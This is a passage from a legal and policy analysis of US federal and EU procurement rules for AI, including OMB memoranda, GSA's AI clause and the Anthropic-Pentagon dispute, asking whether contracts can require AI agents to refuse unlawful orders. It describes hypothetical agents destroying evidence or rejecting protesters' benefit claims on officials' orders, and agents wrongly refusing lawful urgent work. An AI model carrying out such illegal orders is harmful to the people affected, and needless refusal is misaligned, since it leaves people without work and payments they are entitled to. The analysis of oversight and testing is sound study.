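During the contract, the agency monitors the system for new risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and periodically checks whether it is worth the money. When the contract ends, the vendor helps transfer data and other products so the agency can move to a competitor.

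M-25-22 therefore does not require AI agents to refuse any order, but it lets an agency add that requirement to a contract. The agency could define carrying out a clearly illegal order as unacceptable behaviour, test for it with hidden cases and make the vendor correct failures. It could do this without a new OMB memorandum, but an agency that prefers obedient agents can leave the term out.

### M-26-04 and the two principles

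In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It concerns large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts and underlie most current AI agents. OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

The principle of truth-seeking requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

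Both principles cover a model's output to its users, but neither limits the actions an agent takes for them. An agent could destroy evidence on an official's orders, truthfully report that it had done so, and still comply with both principles.

Since December 11, 2025, every new federal solicitation or order for an LLM has had to include terms on compliance with the principles. Where practicable, agencies should add such terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend those contracts. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. M-26-04 lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

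Vendors mostly have to supply information. For every LLM, the agency must request:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer describes appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

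An agency that needs more information can ask about the model's system prompts, the outputs its filters block, its results on bias tests and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs. A reseller may have to disclose how it has modified another company's model. OMB accepts that a reseller may have little information to give if the developer will not cooperate.

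M-26-04 has broad exceptions. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies need only carry out their own checks on models available under a free, open-source licence. Agencies decide whether to apply the principles to AI models other than LLMs.

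OMB also tells agencies to identify certain requirements as material to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough for the government to refuse the vendor or withhold its money. This supports ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it matters for liability under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. But these requirements appear to be the ones about documents. If so, a vendor that supplied every required document would meet them even if its model were badly biased. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* similarly calls the guidance relatively limited, because it bans no particular model and only requires vendors to provide information.

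### How the Energy Department turned it into a contract

An agency can go further than OMB when it writes the contract. In its letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 8, 2026), the Department of Energy tells its contracting officers how to apply M-26-04. The letter includes a ready-made clause and covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

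The clause makes both compliance with the principles and the supply of documents material, but it sets a different standard for each principle. For accuracy, the contractor promises only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs. For neutrality, it promises a result, which is that the system's default answers will not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Someone drafting a law-following clause has the same two kinds of promise available and could use both in one contract, as the department did.

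The contractor must test for bias, partly with "prompt pairs", two prompts that differ only in a detail such as the political party they mention. It must recheck compliance at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule, and give advance notice of material changes to the model or its safety policies. It must also provide features that let the government log and audit interactions. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier.

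If the department finds a material failure, it can send the contractor a written notice and set a deadline for correcting it. A contractor that misses the deadline may lose payment for the affected work, receive a poor performance record or have its contract terminated. The department can also stop using the faulty function. An agency could apply this procedure to a law-following requirement with little rewriting.

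The Department of Energy also has contractors acknowledge that AI outputs are "advisory only". This wording fits a chatbot better than an agent, which can stop a payment or delete a file before anyone reviews its output. A clause for agents would have to regulate their actions as well as their outputs.

The Defense Department followed with its own guidance in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that may violate the principles. Compliance with the executive order and M-26-04 is mandatory, but parts of the department can adapt the template contract wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase. The guidance came less than a year after the department told its officials to put any-lawful-use terms in AI contracts. The department is evidently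 willing to regulate how a model behaves on the subjects the principles cover, but not how it responds to unlawful orders.

### Replacing the two principles

Much of M-26-04 would still work if OMB replaced truth-seeking and neutrality with a duty to refuse unlawful orders.

| Part of M-26-04 | What it does now | What it could do for law-following |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Set standards for truthful and neutral answers | Require refusal of clearly illegal actions and referral of doubtful ones |
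| Acceptable use policy | Describes the uses the developer allows | Show where the developer's rules are stricter than the law |
| Model or system card | Summarizes training, risks and test scores | Report how often the agent obeys illegal orders and refuses lawful ones |
| Further disclosures | Cover prompts, filters and a reseller's changes | Reveal whether a reseller has weakened the agent's refusals |
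| User reports | Alert the agency and vendor to bad outputs | Alert an inspector general to illegal orders that the agent obeyed |
| Material terms | Support termination if the vendor will not correct a violation | Do the same when the agent keeps obeying illegal orders |

The least obvious change is to the role of users. The neutrality principle allows partisan judgements when the user asks for them, which makes sense if the user needs a speech arguing one side of a debate. A law-following agent has to refuse illegal orders even when the user insists, so the new principle could not have this exception. The system also could not depend on users to report violations, because the user may be the official who gave the illegal order.

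OMB would also have to reconsider the exception for national security systems, which appears in all three of its current memoranda. A rule that copied the exception would exempt many of the agents that might replace soldiers and intelligence officers.

If OMB kept the neutrality principle and added a law-following requirement, the two could conflict. Suppose an agent refuses an instruction because following it would break a law against racial discrimination. An administration that disagrees with that reading of the law might call the refusal an ideological judgement built into the model. The contract should therefore state that a refusal required by the law-following clause does not violate the neutrality principle.

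### Whether legality is easier to judge than truth

The principles have proved hard to write into contracts. The GSA mostly dropped them from its own AI clause after two rounds of public comment. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually. EPIC, a privacy organization, and its coalition partners warned that undefined principles would give the government wide discretion to decide whether a model complied. Developers might then alter their models to suit the politics of a particular administration.

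One advantage of a legality standard is that courts have authority to settle disputes over whether an order was illegal, and the agency and the vendor can argue from statutes and earlier cases. Nobody has similar authority to decide whether a summary of a contested historical event is objective. A drafter can also list the laws that count, but would find it hard to list the truths a model must respect.

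In other ways, legality is harder to test than factual accuracy. A tester can check many factual answers against a reference work without knowing who asked or why. But whether a search is legal may depend on whether a warrant exists, what it covers and who carries out the search. The tester then has to invent a whole situation, and the agent has to find or ask for the relevant facts. The consequences of mistakes also differ, since a model that gets a date wrong can correct itself in the next answer, but an agent that wrongly refuses an urgent payment may leave someone without money for food.

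The truth-seeking principle requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty instead of guessing when reliable information is incomplete. A similar approach would be useful for an agent that doubts whether an order is legal, which could pause and refer the order to a lawyer.

A duty to refuse clear violations of a short list of laws would probably be easier to apply than the truth-seeking requirement, because lawyers could agree on most of the test cases in advance. A duty to obey all applicable law would probably be harder to apply, and vendors would have good reason to ask for the same weaker "reasonable efforts" standard that they won on accuracy.

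### Developments up to December 2026

M-26-04 appears to be OMB's latest memorandum on buying AI. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a November analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, lists it and OMB's acquisition memorandum among the instruments the administration kept after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In June, the president gave national security agencies separate instructions. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that these call for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for protecting the most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

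A September executive order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it does not require agencies to change existing contracts. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could change which products fall under purchasing laws that use the current term.

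A law-following clause would last longest in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing. The council that maintains the FAR is rewriting all of it and had begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings by September 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The changes Wiley expects to affect contractors most would reduce requirements for buying commercial products. Most AI agents are commercial products, so a new duty for their vendors would go against the direction of the rewrite. As of late October, the government had no acquisition rule even on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

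Several bills come closer to the subject, but they would not require agents to refuse illegal orders. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three Senate bills from 2026 that would restrict military AI. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would forbid the Defense Department from using AI to profile people based solely on constitutionally protected activities, which would cover an order much like the one against protesters. It would also protect staff who report misuse of AI. But the prohibition would bind the department, so an agent that obeyed an illegal order to profile protesters could still meet every term of its vendor's contract.

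The new Congress takes office in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, among other subjects. Jones Walker also expects hearings on procurement requirements, but doubts that Congress can enact a different AI policy without the president's signature. The funding condition that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose would need that signature too, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

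## The GSA contract clause and the dispute over "any lawful use"

OMB's memoranda bind a vendor only through a contract, and the GSA writes the standard terms for many of the contracts under which agencies buy commercial AI. In 2026 it published an AI clause and then revised it twice. The March draft would have barred vendors' systems from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA published that draft a week after the president ordered agencies to stop using one company's models over such policies. The clause now in force covers AI agents by name, but its reported duties concern data, accuracy and oversight, and none requires an agent to refuse an unlawful order.

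### Why one GSA clause reaches so many vendors

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, also called the Federal Supply Schedule, which works like a catalogue of products with agreed terms and price ceilings. Alston & Bird (2026) report that GSA intended its AI clause to cover the schedule, its governmentwide technology contracts and OASIS+, a set of contracts for services.

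The main AI developers already sell this way. In August 2025 GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule. State and local governments could also buy them through the schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA also negotiates "OneGov" deals, which give all agencies the same terms and prices. MeriTalk counted nearly two dozen within months of the programme's launch in April 2025, many for AI products.

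When GSA changes a standard clause, it updates the schedule's solicitation and sends a mass modification to the vendors already on the schedule. A vendor that rejects the modification risks losing its place there. GSA can therefore propose the same term to thousands of companies at once, but only for sales through its own contracts. The dispute over lawful use began at the Defense Department, which negotiates many of its AI contracts itself.

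### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's usage policy barred two uses that the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to keep open: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department adopted its any-lawful-use policy in January and reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the ultimatum as a demand to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic kept both restrictions.

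On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The formal designation followed in early March. GSA ended its OneGov agreement with Anthropic and removed Claude from the schedule.

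Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation the Defense Department had made under a different statute. After that ruling Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but was still excluded from the department's contracts. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the designations were lawful.

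The government's case rests on accountability. Voters choose Congress and the president, and Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Aircraft manufacturers do not approve each mission, yet if each AI vendor can add its own limits, what the armed forces can do depends on whose model they bought. A vendor might also change its policy after the military has built its plans around the product, or the model might refuse in the middle of an operation, when there is no time to negotiate.

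Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without a person, and a manufacturer is well placed to judge that. It also argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. Agencies can legally buy many kinds of personal records, and AI can combine them into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives at once. A company is also normally free to decide what it will sell and on what terms, and a department that dislikes the terms can go to a competitor.

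That freedom answers much of the complaint about unelected managers, at least while there are competitors to buy from. But it applies to both vendors and buyers, so the Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms and ended its contract without raising much of a problem. The order to all agencies and the designation are harder to defend on this ground, because they also affected agencies and contractors that did not object to Anthropic's limits.

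Both sides accepted that the law limits what the military may do with AI. A duty to refuse unlawful orders adds no limits beyond those in the law, so it fits the government's argument better than Anthropic's two restrictions do. It would still leave open who judges whether an order is lawful.

### What the March draft said

Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the GSA clause to this dispute because the March draft contained one of the conditions that Anthropic had resisted. The timing also suggests a connection, although GSA first circulated a draft in January, before the ultimatum, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026).

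GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. Under the licence, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the service provider. A service provider is a company, such as a model developer, that supplies the AI system but has not signed the contract.

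The draft clause would have taken precedence over commercial agreements, so a developer's ban on a lawful use would not have bound a government customer, even one that had accepted the developer's terms when it opened its account.

GSA softened the sentence on refusals by adding that it should not be read to require retraining a model or altering its weights. Vendors restrict their systems through methods that include training, system prompts and separate filters that block certain requests. A vendor would have had to remove filters and prompts that enforced its discretionary policies, but it could argue that a refusal learned in training was allowed to stay. Two agents could then give an official the same refusal, with only the vendor that used a filter or prompt in breach.

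The March draft also let the parties to an individual order revise the paragraph containing the licence and the sentence on refusals, if both agreed. A cautious agency could have negotiated an exception for refusals on legal grounds, and a vendor whose product the agency badly wanted might have kept some of its usage policy. But an agency that wanted obedience could reject any change and keep the standard text.

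### Whether a refusal based on law would have breached it

The answer depends on why the refusal counts as "discretionary", a word the draft did not define.

Some laws bind the vendor directly. For example, federal law forbids anyone to produce sexual images of children, so a company that blocks requests for them is obeying the law, not exercising discretion. The draft is very unlikely to have required vendors to fulfill such requests, since under another paragraph contractors had to keep improving how they detect and reduce "illegal or prohibited content".

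Many other laws bind only the official. If a manager at the benefits agency orders an agent to reject protesters' claims, the manager violates the Constitution, but the Constitution generally does not bind the private company that sold the agent. No law compels the company to make its agent refuse. A lawyer for the agency could therefore call the refusal a discretionary company policy. The better reading is that the company would still have been safe, because the ban on refusals was part of a licence that covered only lawful purposes. The agency could not have used that licence to demand something unlawful.

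The wording could have done damage in cases where an order's legality was doubtful. Suppose the agent refuses to buy claimants' phone location records, and a court later holds that the purchase was lawful. The licence therefore covered the use all along, and the agent refused because its vendor was mistaken about the law. The vendor also chose how cautious to make the agent, which looks very much like a discretionary policy. A vendor that wanted to avoid this risk would have set its agents to obey whenever an order was arguably legal.

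The draft defined Data Outputs to include any "action produced by the AI System". If the ban on refusing "data outputs" and "analyses" used the term in that sense, it covered an agent that declined to stop a payment as well as a chatbot that declined to write a memo. The ban spelled the term in lower case, which leaves slightly unclear whether the definition applied.

The draft also did not specify who would decide whether a refused use was lawful. In practice the agency would have decided first, because it could suspend the system until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues" to the agency's satisfaction. The vendor could have disputed the agency's view of the law afterwards, while the system remained suspended.

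The March wording did not expressly require an agent to refuse unlawful orders. It probably allowed an agent to refuse clearly illegal orders but gave the vendor a financial reason to let the agent obey those that were less clearly illegal.

### From March to September

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and issued the final clause on September 28, effective October 19. The clause is numbered 552.239-7001 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), GSA's supplement to the FAR.

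| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it left undefined | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Limited to the contract's scope of work | No reported return to the March licence |
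| Refusals | None based on discretionary policies | No ban | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, but leaves other laws and mandatory clauses in place |
| Companies behind the contractor | The contractor answers for them | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
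| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The most important changes for law-following came in the June draft. PilieroMazza (2026) reports that the new licence covered only the contract's scope of work. An agency that bought an agent to process benefit claims could use it for that, but could not claim a right to every other lawful use. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft also dropped the ban on refusals.

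The September revisions do not appear to restore either term. FedScoop mentions no such change in its account of them, but GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. A vendor that relies on the absence of these terms should check its own contract, especially because an agency can add an any-lawful-use term to a particular order.

The clause still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements, which had been a major industry complaint (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). But it overrides them only where the two conflict. If the clause does not say what the government may use the system for, a vendor's usage policy that bans some lawful uses may not conflict with it, and the ban can stand.

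### How GSA put the clause into force

GSA used a class deviation, an authorised departure from acquisition regulations for a whole class of contracts. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, set out the procedure in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), a memorandum that GSA has since updated. It allows contracting officers to use new text at once and requires them to include it in new solicitations from its effective date. They can also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, which requires another round of public comment.

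GSA could adopt a law-following clause by the same route within months. But the memorandum carries out an executive order meant to shorten the rulebook, and it tells agencies to minimise rules unless they are based on a statute or executive order, essential to sound procurement, or in line with the rewrite of the FAR. Supporters of a law-following clause could cite the principle of lawful use in Executive Order 13960, though that principle binds agencies and not their suppliers. They could also argue that sound procurement requires excluding agents that will commit crimes for their users, but neither argument would succeed without an administration willing to adopt the clause.

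According to the same memorandum, the GSAR may not require a certification from a vendor unless a particular federal statute allows it. A clause that made each vendor formally certify its agent as law-following could violate that rule. GSA could more easily ask for test results and records, which are also more informative.

### An unlawful order under the final clause

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists an "agentic system" among the products the clause covers, alongside chatbots, generative assistants and document tools that use an LLM. The clause does not cover agents without an LLM or those in which the LLM is incidental to the product.

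Suppose a manager orders a covered agent to reject every protester's claim, and the agent complies. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the system's factual answers accurate, and the agent may have described its rejections accurately. The contractor must give the government a means of human oversight, but the person overseeing the agent is the manager who gave the order. The contractor must also keep government data safe, and the agent leaked nothing. The contractor has apparently met every duty in the clause even though the agency has violated the Constitution.

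No reported part of the clause protects an agent's refusal to follow an illegal order. The June draft tied suspension to performance issues, but GSA can now suspend use of the system at any time. Officials could use that power to stop an agent that obeys illegal orders, but they could also use it to get rid of one that refuses them.

### What a law-following duty could reuse

The most useful part of the clause is the government's right to run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Those factors could include how often an agent obeys unlawful orders, so GSA could probably start such tests under the current wording. The more detailed March draft required contractors to supply tools for running the government's benchmarks on the deployed system and allowed the government to withhold its test questions.

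However, the clause doesn't set a standard for passing the test. If an agent obeyed half of the illegal orders in a test, GSA could suspend it but would struggle to show that the vendor had breached the contract. Adding one sentence that sets a maximum rate of obedience to clearly illegal orders would make exceeding that rate a breach.

When an agent works through intermediate steps, the clause also requires the system to summarize the steps it records and make the summary available in the user interface, if there is one. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the summary must be available in an administrative audit trail and through an application programming interface, which lets other software retrieve it. An inspector general's office could use the programming interface to collect records automatically, without asking the official who gave the orders.

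But the duty covers only the steps the system records. The March draft set a higher minimum that included decision points, the reasons for passing a task to one model instead of another, and links to the sources the system used. The final clause requires "commercially reasonable" means of oversight. A law-following clause would have to list what the agent must record, starting with the instruction, the user who gave it, and whether the agent refused.

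The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a change that materially decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". A change that made an agent more obedient to illegal orders would arguably qualify. But a week is a long time for an agent that handles thousands of claims a day, and a vendor that never tests for this may not notice the change. The March draft would have helped by asking vendors to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a new major version before withdrawing the old one.

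Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. They may seldom learn that an agent has obeyed an illegal order, because privacy rules restrict what they can see. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, which barred vendor staff from reading government data except where strictly necessary. The final clause likewise lets hosting and support companies see government data only to the extent necessary. These limits protect the public from vendors that might misuse tax or medical records, and GSA should not loosen them so that vendors can watch for illegal orders.

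Flowdown is the part that fits worst. Subcontractors now take on duties only to the extent that they handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had argued for this approach over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship". That makes sense for a clause about data, because a developer that has published a model but never sees tax records cannot leak them.

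Whether an agent refuses an illegal order depends largely on how its developer trained it, but the developer may never handle government data. If a contractor downloads a model with public weights, runs it on its own servers and sells an agency an agent built on it, the contractor handles all the data, so the developer may have no duties under the clause. The contractor can add a filter or train the model further, but it did not create the model's basic tendencies. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that the contractor may depend on the developer even to learn about changes to the model.

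The June draft gave developers separate duties. A law-following clause could return to that structure for refusals and leave the data duties as they are. If a model is freely published and no developer is in the supply chain, the contractor would have to bear the whole duty, which would give the contractor a good reason to test models before choosing one.

GSA's limit on decommissioning costs matters less than it may seem. These are the costs of removing a system after the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000. The March draft set no cap but imposed this liability only for breaches of the "unbiased AI" principles. The cap does not address compensation for people harmed by an agent's illegal acts, so a law-following clause would need its own rule on that.

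### What vendors won

In March, GSA did not plan to negotiate. It gave companies two weeks to comment on the first draft, then extended the deadline to April 3. In its notice to vendors on the schedule (GSA, 2026), it promised to consider relevant comments but not to answer them. By June it had opened a formal comment period and scheduled a public listening session, and it received more than 75 comments over the summer.

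Some of GSA's most important suppliers commented on the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) notes that the group's members make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts. The group objected to applying the clause whenever an LLM processed government data, and the final version applies only when the data go directly into the LLM or come out of it. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the "unbiased AI" principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

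Most of these complaints had some effect. GSA dropped most of the principles and all four sets of supplier duties, and it protected more of the vendors' intellectual property. It exempted fully open models, but not models that publish only their weights, from having to meet the rules on foreign control through flowdown. PSC also asked for a phased introduction, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it.

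GSA attributed the June revisions to comments on the earlier draft, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final language includes changes some industry groups had requested. This is fairly good evidence that companies had bargaining power, but they were not the only critics. EPIC and other civil society groups also opposed the "unbiased AI" principles, and the new definition of information about how the government uses AI resembles a proposal by the law professor Jessica Tillipman. GSA may also have decided that some of its first ideas were impossible to enforce.

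When Anthropic, acting alone, rejected a demand similar to the any-lawful-purpose licence in GSA's draft, it lost its place on the GSA schedule. Within four months, GSA had removed the licence from the draft after comments from across the industry. The Pentagon, which had started the dispute, kept its policy. Still, a vendor that objects through a trade association takes much less risk than one that publicly defies a department, and the association can speak for suppliers that the government cannot easily replace.

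Vendors would probably use the same power against parts of a law-following clause. Such a clause needs promises about how a model behaves and duties for developers, and vendors got GSA to weaken the former and narrow the latter. They had less success against government testing, suspension and the priority of the government's terms, which all survived. A proposal that began with tests and records would therefore be more likely to succeed than one that began with a guarantee that the agent will refuse to break the law.

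Some vendors might even support a narrow guarantee. A company that wants its agents to refuse clearly illegal orders must now rely on its own policy, which the government may treat as interference. If the contract required those refusals, the company could cite the government's own terms, and competitors could not win the business by promising agents that would obey such orders.

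## European Union procurement law and model clauses for AI

In the European Union, procurement directives govern how a public buyer chooses a supplier and which conditions it may set. The AI Act places duties on companies that sell certain AI systems and on organisations that use them, whether or not a government is involved. The European Commission also supports optional model contract clauses for public buyers. None of these requires an AI agent to refuse an unlawful order, but the directives allow a buyer to ask for an agent that does.

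### What a buyer may ask for

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) is the main procurement law for most public bodies, and each EU country has written it into national law. It covers purchases above set values, such as about €140,000 for goods or services bought by a central government department. Buyers must treat bidders equally, publish their requirements and keep those requirements proportionate to the purchase.

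Suppose a city wants an AI agent to process housing benefit claims. It can start with the technical specification, which describes the product and rules out any offer that does not match. The directive allows specifications based on performance, so the city could cap the share of clearly illegal test orders that the agent carries out. The specification must be precise enough for bidders to know what the city wants, and it may not restrict competition without good reason. The city generally could not require one company's model by name, even if that model refused illegal orders better than any other.

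The city then uses award criteria to rank the remaining offers. It could give extra points to an agent that obeys fewer illegal orders than the specification allows, and to one that refuses fewer legal orders. It has to publish these criteria and normally their weights, and it must be able to check bidders' claims. A city buying its first agent may not yet know how much weight to give a refusal test. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes a Finnish case about competitive dialogue, a procedure in which the buyer discusses solutions with bidders before they make final offers. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, considers that the buyer may announce a range for each weight and set the exact weight after the discussions.

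Performance conditions govern how the winning bidder carries out the contract. The city could require the bidder to run new tests after every model update and to give the city's auditor access to the agent's log. The city has to announce such conditions before bidders make their offers.

The directive also requires EU countries to ensure that contractors obey environmental, social and labour law while performing public contracts. A buyer can refuse to award a contract to a bidder that does not comply with these laws. Like the usual promise in government contracts to obey the law, this duty covers the company's own conduct, such as its support staff's working hours, but not the orders its AI agent accepts from the city.

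### Why a buyer cannot set policy for the whole company

Award criteria and performance conditions must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. The directive defines this link broadly, so a condition can concern any aspect of the product at any stage of its life, including how the supplier makes it. Two judgments on earlier directives shaped this rule.

In the first, Helsinki invited bids to run city bus routes and offered extra points for buses with low nitrogen oxide emissions and low noise. The city's own bus company won. A competitor complained that hardly anyone else had the gas-powered buses needed to earn all the points. The European Court of Justice upheld this kind of criterion in *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002). According to isurv's summary, *Concordia Bus Finland Oy AB v Helsingin Kaupunki*, environmental criteria must be linked to the subject matter, appear in the tender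 documents, respect principles such as non-discrimination and not give the buyer unrestricted freedom of choice. The Court added that a criterion does not breach equal treatment just because a company connected with the buyer is especially well placed to meet it.

The judgment helps a buyer of law-following agents in two ways. It let Helsinki consider cleaner air, which benefited residents more than the city's transport budget, and an agent's refusals likewise mainly protect people outside the purchase. The reasoning also suggests that a city could keep its requirement when only two or three vendors can meet it, as long as the requirement was not written to favour one of them.

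The second case, *Commission v Netherlands* (2012), concerned a tender for coffee machines in which the province of North Holland asked for the Max Havelaar fair trade label and the EKO organic label, or labels with similar criteria. According to the European Court of Justice, the province also required evidence of "sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business" from bidders. The Court accepted that a buyer can reward fair trade ingredients, because that criterion covered only the ingredients to be supplied and not a bidder's general purchasing policy. It added that social considerations may concern people other than the product's users.

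The province still lost most of the case. It had relied on the labels when it should have listed the standards behind them. Its demand for socially responsible business was also unclear and not a permitted test of a bidder's technical ability. A recital in the 2014 directive (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) then ruled out conditions about a bidder's general corporate policy, such as a requirement to have a policy on social or environmental responsibility.

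The city may therefore require the benefits agent it buys to refuse clearly illegal orders. But European buyers cannot require a vendor to adopt a company-wide policy on lawful AI, or to build the same refusals into agents it sells to other customers, such as banks and hospitals. The vendor may still choose to sell the same agent to everyone.

Requirements about training are a harder case. The directive allows conditions on how a supplier makes the product, so the city could probably ask for a model trained on examples of lawful official conduct, if that was proportionate. When a developer trains one model for all its customers, this condition also changes what the others receive. But it would still concern the product the city is buying, so a court would probably accept it more readily than a demand about the vendor's other products. Asking for particular behavior is safer because the city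 can test that more easily than it can inspect a developer's training.

If a private laboratory one day offers a certificate for law-following agents, the lesson of the coffee case is that the city should describe the behaviour it wants and accept equivalent proof from other laboratories.

### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it could become a provider.

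The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and many systems for policing, border control, courts and hiring. A provider can argue that a system is not high-risk because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as many benefits agents would.

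The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data and keep technical documentation. It must design the system to log events, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the rules. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

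The city must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. As a public body, it must also register its use of the system in an EU database and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment covers who may be harmed, how, and what the city will do if harm occurs. An official preparing it could list unlawful orders from managers as a risk.

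The Act's risk management duty comes fairly close to requiring high-risk systems to refuse such orders, though the Act does not say that they must. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and, where technically feasible, reduce the resulting risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design. A provider could foresee a manager misusing a benefits agent by telling it to punish protesters. The provider might train the agent to refuse, or it might decide that a warning in the manual and a human overseer are enough, and nothing in the Act clearly says otherwise.

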